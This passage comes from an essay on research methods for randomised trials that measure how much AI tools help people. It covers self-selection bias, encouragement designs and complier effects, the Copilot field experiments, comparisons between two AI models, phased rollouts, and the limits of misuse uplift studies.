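- define the target population, including its expertise and AI literacy, and report how the actual sample compares with it, overall and in each group
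- state how many people they screened, enrolled, kept to the end and analysed, with a flow diagram
- measure AI literacy, expertise and performance on the task before random assignment
- track dropout in each group, interview people who withdraw and look for differences between the groups
- report every exclusion with its reason, and show the results with and without the excluded people

The guidelines also suggest reporting each finding as an effect for a named population, task and comparison, and stating that any broader claim needs more evidence. This would make it harder to present a result from volunteers as a fact about workers in general.

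The ratio of people screened to people enrolled leaves out everyone who ignored the advert, so researchers could follow the guidelines closely without revealing their trial's participation rate. None of the 33 items mentions participation weights, selection models or bounds, although one is a general request for sensitivity analyses. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* presents the list as a starting point that still needs expert review and pilot testing. Reporting the number of people invited as well would take almost no effort when researchers recruit from a mailing list. When they recruit through posters and social media, nobody can count the people who saw the advert, and the best substitute is to compare participants with a separate survey of the target population.

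## Study designs that limit self-selection

Corrections made after a study ends depend on assumptions about the people who are missing. Researchers can rely less on these assumptions if they design the study so that fewer people decline to take part, or so that participants' choices bias the results less. The table shows which choices each design protects against.

| Design | Taking part | Choosing tasks | Using the AI | Staying to the end |
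|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging a random half to use AI | Partly | Partly | Yes, for compliers | No |
| Letting a random third choose | No | No | Yes | No |
| Recruiting without mentioning AI | Partly | No | No | No |
| Giving everyone the same task | No | Yes | No | No |
| Comparing two AI models | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Phased rollout | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | Mostly |
| Natural field experiment | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Partly |

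### Encouraging people to use AI

In an encouragement design, all participants may use AI, and researchers encourage a randomly chosen half to use it, for example with a free account, a training session or a reminder. METR's trials lost programmers who rely on AI and tasks that AI helps most. In an encouragement design, those programmers can join without giving up AI, and they have no reason to hold back those tasks.

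The design divides people into three groups:

- Always-takers use AI whether or not researchers encourage them.
- Compliers use AI if encouraged and don't use it otherwise.
- Never-takers don't use AI either way.

Suppose 60% of the encouraged half use AI, compared with 20% of the other half. Random assignment makes the two halves alike, apart from chance. So 20% of people are always-takers, 40% are never-takers because they don't use AI even when encouraged, and the remaining 40% are compliers.

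Now suppose 34% of the encouraged half succeed at a task, compared with 26% of the other half. Encouragement doesn't change what always-takers or never-takers do, so the whole difference of 8 points must come from the compliers. Their average gain is

(34 − 26) / (0.60 − 0.20) = 20 points

The next table gives success rates for each group that would produce these totals.

| Group | Share of people | Success if not encouraged | Success if encouraged |
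|---|---|---|---|
| Always-takers | 20% | 50% (with AI) | 50% (with AI) |
| Compliers | 40% | 25% (without AI) | 45% (with AI) |
| Never-takers | 40% | 15% (without AI) | 15% (without AI) |
| Everyone | 100% | 26% | 34% |

If researchers compared users with non-users in the encouraged half, they would find success rates of 47% and 15%, a difference of 32 points. That is 12 points more than the compliers' gain of 20, because in this example the people who use AI are also better at the task.

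In 1996, the economists Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens and the statistician Donald Rubin set out the assumptions behind this calculation:

- Researchers choose at random whom to encourage.
- Encouragement increases AI use.
- Encouragement affects results only by changing whether people use AI.
- Nobody does the opposite of what they are encouraged to do, for example by giving up AI because the reminders annoy them.
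- Encouraging one person doesn't affect anyone else's results.

The third assumption is often the most doubtful. A training session might teach people something useful about the task itself, even if they never open the AI. If that raised everyone's success by 2 points, only 6 of the 8 points would come from AI, and the compliers' true gain would be 15 points, not the estimated 20. The error is larger when encouragement has less effect on AI use. If encouragement raised use by only 10 points, the same 2 points would add 20 points to the estimate.

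*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers gave a random group of staff access to an AI assistant and used that assignment to estimate the effect of actually using it. Nobody else had the assistant, so there were no always-takers. But the paper raises the concern that access could have affected staff even when they didn't use the AI's suggestions. For example, someone might read a suggestion, reject it and write a better answer as a result.

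Encouragement designs keep committed AI users in the study but can't show how much those users gain. In the example, researchers can see that always-takers succeed 50% of the time with AI, but not how often they would succeed without it. Even if never-takers would gain nothing, the average gain across everyone could be 8 points if always-takers would also succeed 50% of the time without AI, or 16 points if they would succeed only 10% of the time.

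This problem gets worse as AI use spreads. If 90% of programmers already use AI and encouragement raises that to 95%, only one programmer in twenty is a complier. Researchers would have to multiply the difference between the halves by 20, which would also multiply any error in it. Encouragement also doesn't prevent attrition, and may cause some if people tire of being nudged.

### Field experiments at three companies

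*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed three experiments that companies had run to decide whether to adopt GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. At the time, Copilot mainly suggested how to complete the code a developer was typing. The experiments covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer.

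| | Microsoft | Accenture | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People randomised | 1,746 | 320 | 3,054 |
| Start | September 2022 | July 2023 | Autumn 2023 |
| Design | Half got access | 61% got access | Everyone got access, in random order |
| Encouragement | Emails | Emails, training and managers' encouragement | None |
| Effect of using Copilot on weekly completed tasks | +27% | +18% | +54% |
| 95% interval | +2% to +53% | −19% to +55% | −30% to +138% |

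The numbers randomised add up to more than 4,867 because Cui and colleagues later excluded some people. In an appendix, they report dropping 225 people at Microsoft, nearly all because they weren't software developers.

At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers with access signed up in the first two weeks, possibly because many overlooked the email. Microsoft sent two reminders in February 2023, and within two weeks take-up had reached 42.5%. In the control group, 0.5% had access because their work required it. To estimate the effect of using Copilot after the reminders, researchers had to multiply the difference between the groups by 2.4, compared with about 12 at the initial take-up.

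Cui and colleagues therefore gave more weight to weeks in which the two groups differed more in their use of Copilot. Developers counted as users from the first time they tried it, even if they later stopped. Combining data from the three companies, Cui and colleagues estimate that using Copilot increased the number of completed tasks by 26%, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 46%.

This estimate is for compliers, who may gain more or less than other developers. Cui and colleagues suggest that junior developers might be more likely to read every email and also have more to gain. The people who respond might instead be less active developers, who write little code and so gain little. Less experienced developers were in fact more likely to adopt Copilot, and they gained more from it. This sorting on gains would, on its own, make the result for users higher than the average for all developers.

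A second comparison, between developers who had adopted Copilot and those who hadn't yet, assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way over time without it. It gives an increase of 8% at Microsoft and 53% at Accenture, compared with 27% and 18% from random assignment. Cui and colleagues infer that the direction of selection may differ between companies, although the estimates are noisy enough that some of the gap could be due to chance.

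The experiments avoided several of the problems that affected METR's trials. At Microsoft, the control group received no messages about the experiment, so developers couldn't opt out to avoid working without AI. Developers did their normal work, and the researchers counted completed tasks from the company's records. Nobody had to submit tasks in advance or report results, so developers had little opportunity to withhold tasks or drop out.

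Microsoft ended the experiment earlier than planned because developers in the control group had heard about AI coding tools and were asking for access. A company that ran the same experiment today would probably face those requests from the start.

Attrition can also happen for reasons unrelated to participants' choices. Accenture abandoned another experiment after laying off 42% of the participants, and no data on Copilot use remain. When Cui and colleagues include this experiment, using cautious assumptions about who used Copilot, the combined estimate falls from 26% to 21%.

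The 26% is out of date as a measure of how much AI helps programmers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) estimate in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* that code-completion tools increased the number of code changes by 40%, and that the cumulative increase reached 180% with autonomous agents. Gains in finished software were much smaller. The study covered more than 100,000 developers, but the researchers matched users with similar non-users instead of assigning the tools at random. Developers who adopted agents early may have differed from their matches in ways the data don't record.

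### Letting some participants choose

Researchers can directly measure sorting on gains, the tendency of people who benefit more from AI to choose it, by dividing a trial into three groups. One group works without AI, one works with it, and in the third each person chooses. For example, the success rates might be 20% without AI, 32% with AI and 29% in the choice group, where 60% of people choose AI.

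The people in the choice group who decline AI work just as they would in the control group. Only the choosers can raise the choice group's success rate above the control group's, and they make up 60% of it, so their average gain is

(29 − 20) / 0.6 = 15 points

Choosers use AI in both the choice group and the AI group. Any difference between those two groups must therefore come from the 40% who would decline AI if they could. Their average gain is

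(32 − 29) / 0.4 = 7.5 points

People who choose AI gain 15 points on average, compared with 12 for everyone. An ordinary two-group trial would measure the 12-point average but not the difference between people who choose AI and those who don't. A company that plans to make AI optional needs the 15-point figure, because only people who choose AI would use it.

These calculations never compare choosers directly with decliners, who may differ in ability, as they seemed to in the negotiation experiment described earlier.

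The design assumes that being allowed to choose doesn't change how well people work. It also assumes that everyone in the AI group uses AI and nobody in the control group does. Experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested keeping the control group away from AI with measures such as lending participants restricted laptops, blocking AI websites on the network and scheduling the groups at different times. They also suggested an amnesty after the study, when participants could admit to using AI without losing their pay. Researchers can then check how the result changes without those participants, though excluding them creates a new selection problem if they are the ones who struggled most.

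The main drawback is that this design needs many people. With 100 people in each of the three groups, the choosers' gain of 15 points has a margin of error of about 20 points, and the others' gain of 7.5 points has a margin of about 32. Researchers would need more than 3,700 people in each group to show reliably that the two gains differ.

Researchers can do better by asking everyone beforehand whether they would choose to use AI, then randomly assigning all of them to work with or without it. With the same 300 people, they could compare about 90 who said yes and were given AI with about 90 who said yes but worked without it. This reduces the margin of error on the gain for people who would choose AI to about 13 points. However, people's answers may not match what they would actually choose.

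Neither version solves METR's problem, because volunteers must still accept a chance of working without AI. This limit applies to every design, since researchers can't measure how much AI helps committed users unless some of them agree to work without it.

Researchers can make it easier for people to agree to work without AI. METR has considered several options, including shorter, more intense experiments, possibly with higher pay. A programmer who won't give up AI for half of their work over several months might do so for one well-paid day.

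### Recruiting without mentioning AI

To limit self-selection, Contractor and Reyes (2026) did not mention AI in any of the recruitment material for *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. In spring 2025, they used emails, flyers, group chats and a website to recruit students at Middlebury College in the United States for "a study on learning".

Students signed up for a session in which they had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. The researchers assigned the topic at random, so students couldn't pick one that suited them. Some sessions allowed AI and others banned it, and students generally found out which kind they were in only after they arrived. Of the 256 students who signed up, 211 came, and attendance was almost identical for the two kinds of session, at 82.5% and 82.3%.

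Students earned $5 if they came only to the first session and $50 if they also came back a week later for a second test, and 97% returned. The vague advert partly addressed self-selection at sign-up, the assigned topics prevented students from choosing their own tasks, and the payment schedule discouraged them from dropping out.

Students who were allowed to use AI could still choose whether to, and about 70% did, compared with almost none of the others. Access raised scores on the first test by 7.2 percentage points, from an average of 56% in the control group. Dividing this increase by the difference in the share of students who used AI gives a gain of about 10 points among those who used it because they were allowed to. These students were more likely to be frequent users of AI in their coursework, so the estimate is weak evidence about the 30% who chose not to use it.

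Students with access to AI were more likely to break the rules during the test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this, rather than learning, could account for about a fifth of the measured gain. A week later, when nobody broke the rules, the AI group was still 3.9 points ahead, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

The experiment can't show how much bias the vague advert removed, because the researchers didn't recruit a second group with an advert that mentioned AI. There may have been little bias to remove, since more than 80% of Middlebury students already used AI and even an advert about AI would have attracted people from much the same population. Women and first-year students were still over-represented in the sample, although participants' grades matched those of the student body.

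Researchers could test directly whether mentioning AI affects who signs up by mentioning it in a random half of the invitations. List recommends randomising features of recruitment such as the wording of the invitation, alongside the randomised payments described earlier. If the people recruited with the two invitations gain different amounts from AI, the wording affects who signs up in a way that changes the measured uplift. The researchers would learn this even if both invitations attracted the same number of people, as Brandon's two flyers for light bulbs did.

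#### How much can researchers conceal?

Researchers can advertise "a study on learning" without deceiving participants if they explain the AI, the risks and the random assignment before anyone agrees to start. Some people will leave at that point, but researchers can first ask them about their age, education and experience with AI, then count those who leave and compare them with those who stay. Researchers have no such record of people who ignore an advert about AI.

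Researchers can conceal much less in misuse studies. People need to know that a study involves biological weapons before they decide whether to take part, because the work may expose them to dangerous information or to questions from a future employer. They should also know that researchers will monitor them and may check their background. A researcher could still put a neutral title on the recruitment poster and explain the rest in an interview. But it would be wrong to wait until people had begun the work to explain this, or to tell them that the tasks were about something else.

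Concealment also wouldn't attract attackers, though it could reduce the over-representation of people who are keen on AI or fascinated by biosecurity.

### Giving everyone the same task

If researchers choose the task, participants can't hold back the tasks that AI helps most. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), a trial at Google, every developer did the same coding task and was randomly assigned to turn the AI features on or off. The researchers trained all participants to use the company's AI tools, partly as an extra incentive to join, so even developers assigned to work without AI got something useful.

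In red-teaming, STAR's assigned instructions similarly limited participants' choice of what to look for.

In a study with a fixed task, researchers rather than participants choose the work. If the researchers choose a task that suits AI, the study will overestimate how much AI helps with ordinary work, however carefully they randomise. There were signs in METR's first trial that AI is less helpful on work people know well, so an unfamiliar task may also favour AI.

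METR has also considered reducing task selection by assigning each developer to work either with AI on every task or without it on every task. It expects more developers to refuse to take part under this design, since they could end up with no AI at all. The design would also need more developers for the same precision, because researchers could no longer compare each person's work with and without AI.

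### Comparing two AI models

If too few people will work without AI, researchers can give everyone an AI and vary which one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot, published in November, in which METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time for the same task, speeding up a script that trains an AI model.

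People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of about 1.8 times.

Nobody had to give up AI, so developers who depend on it had much less reason to stay away or leave early. The fixed task also prevented them from withholding work. Some selection could remain, because people used to the newest models might not want to spend a day with an old one. Participants also decided how much of the work to give the AI. If heavy users gain more from a better model, the result depends on how many heavy users signed up.

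Anthropic's trials of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 took place at different times with different people, so a difference in results could come from the participants rather than the models. Random assignment between two models also avoids this problem. In METR's pilot, both groups came from the same pool, so only chance could make one group more able than the other.

The pilot can't show how much faster people work with either model than without AI, because nobody made that comparison. If Opus 4.6 doubles people's speed on this task, Fable 5 makes them about 3.6 times as fast as they would be alone. If Opus 4.6 slows them down by a fifth, Fable 5 makes them only about 1.4 times as fast. Both figures assume that the 1.8 ratio between the models would hold at the level of performance people reach without AI.

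For some decisions, the comparison between models is more useful. A company that already gives its staff Opus 4.6 wants to know whether Fable 5 is worth the extra cost. A developer deciding whether to release a new model may want to know how much it would help an attacker who can already use the old one. But small increases can compound. If each new model makes a dangerous task 1.3 times as likely to succeed, five releases multiply the chance by about 3.7, even though no single comparison looks alarming. To detect this, researchers would need to keep an early model, or a group without AI, as a fixed reference point.

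### Phased rollouts

Companies often can't give a new tool to everyone on the same day. If they choose the order at random, researchers can compare the people who have the tool with those still waiting for it. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that this design is underused, and that it adds little cost because companies already stagger many releases.

A phased rollout addresses most of the self-selection in an ordinary trial. It can cover everyone in the organisation instead of only those who answer an advert, and it measures the work they already do. People waiting for the tool know they will get it, so they have less reason to object or leave. They can still choose not to use it once they have it, but researchers can treat early access as encouragement and estimate the effect on compliers, the people who use the tool early only if they are given early access.

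The manufacturer in Cui and colleagues' study used this design. It invited developers in random order each week, and all 3,054 had access within six weeks. That was quick enough to keep people from complaining, but it left very little time to compare developers with and without Copilot. The resulting interval, from −30% to +138%, is the widest of the three, although this company had the most developers. Microsoft got a more precise estimate because it kept its groups apart for much longer, until its control group began asking for Copilot.

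Colleagues also share what they learn. If a developer with early access passes AI-written code to a teammate who is still waiting, the tool will look less useful than it is. Companies can reduce this by giving access to whole teams at once, as the manufacturer did, and as Microsoft did for about two thirds of its participants.

A staggered rollout limits self-selection only if the order in which teams get the tool doesn't depend on how much they want it. If a company starts with the teams that ask for it, the early group consists of volunteers, and comparing them with the other teams brings back the bias. Even a random order can't remove selection among companies, because those willing to run an experiment may be the ones that expect to benefit, as Ahlin argued about lenders.

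#### When nobody randomises the order

Sometimes events outside researchers' control produce groups that are nearly as comparable as random ones. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes these natural experiments as more realistic than trials but harder to control. For example, a server shortage might delay a chatbot's release in one region until a month after its release in another. If outcomes in the two regions would otherwise have been the same, the difference between them during that month estimates the effect of access.

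*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) shows why such events are valuable. It uses public records to study what happened after developers adopted Claude Code. The researchers pretended each developer had adopted it a year earlier and, as expected, found no effect at the false date. Adjusting for developers' previous work didn't change the results.

Neither check rules out that people adopt Claude Code when they begin a different kind of project. A developer about to write a program in an unfamiliar language has a good reason to start using an AI agent that week, and would have used the new language anyway. According to the paper, settling this would require something outside developers' control, such as a regional release of a free version, a change in price or an eligibility cutoff. With a cutoff, researchers could compare people who just qualified for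 a subscription with people who just missed out, since the two groups should be very similar.

### Natural field experiments and misuse

List's preferred solution to sign-up bias is a natural field experiment, in which people go about their usual activities without knowing they are in an experiment. For example, a company that sells a coding assistant could give a random half of its subscribers a better model and compare how much work the two halves finish. Subscribers don't sign up for the study, so what it involves can't affect who takes part.

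The subscribers are still a selected group, because they chose to buy a coding assistant. As with List's opt-in programmes, this is not a problem when the question is about subscribers, but the result wouldn't apply to programmers who have never wanted an assistant.

Subscribers can still affect the results by choosing how much to use the better model and which work to use it for. Those with the worse model may also cancel, after which the company can't observe their work. People who don't know about an experiment can't consent to it, so the method suits only changes that a company could reasonably make without asking, such as testing a new version of a feature.

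Most questions about misuse don't meet those conditions. To measure how much an AI helps attackers, a developer would have to give a random group of real users a model without safeguards and wait to see whether more of them caused harm than in a control group. No responsible developer would do that, and the results would come too late to inform the decision whether to release the model.

The effect would also be almost impossible to detect. Suppose a developer split 200 million users into two equal groups, and one user in ten million attempted an attack. Each group would contain about ten attackers. If AI raised an attacker's chance of success from 5% to 10%, the expected number of successful attacks would be 0.5 in one group and 1 in the other, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

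A phased rollout that varies access to dangerous help has the same problems, but developers can safely use one to test protections. They could introduce a stricter filter for a random half of accounts first and count how many suspicious requests still get an answer. The accounts would include those of real attackers, who never volunteer for trials. The count would measure how well the filter works on requests it can recognise, but not how much the answers would have helped anyone carry out an attack.
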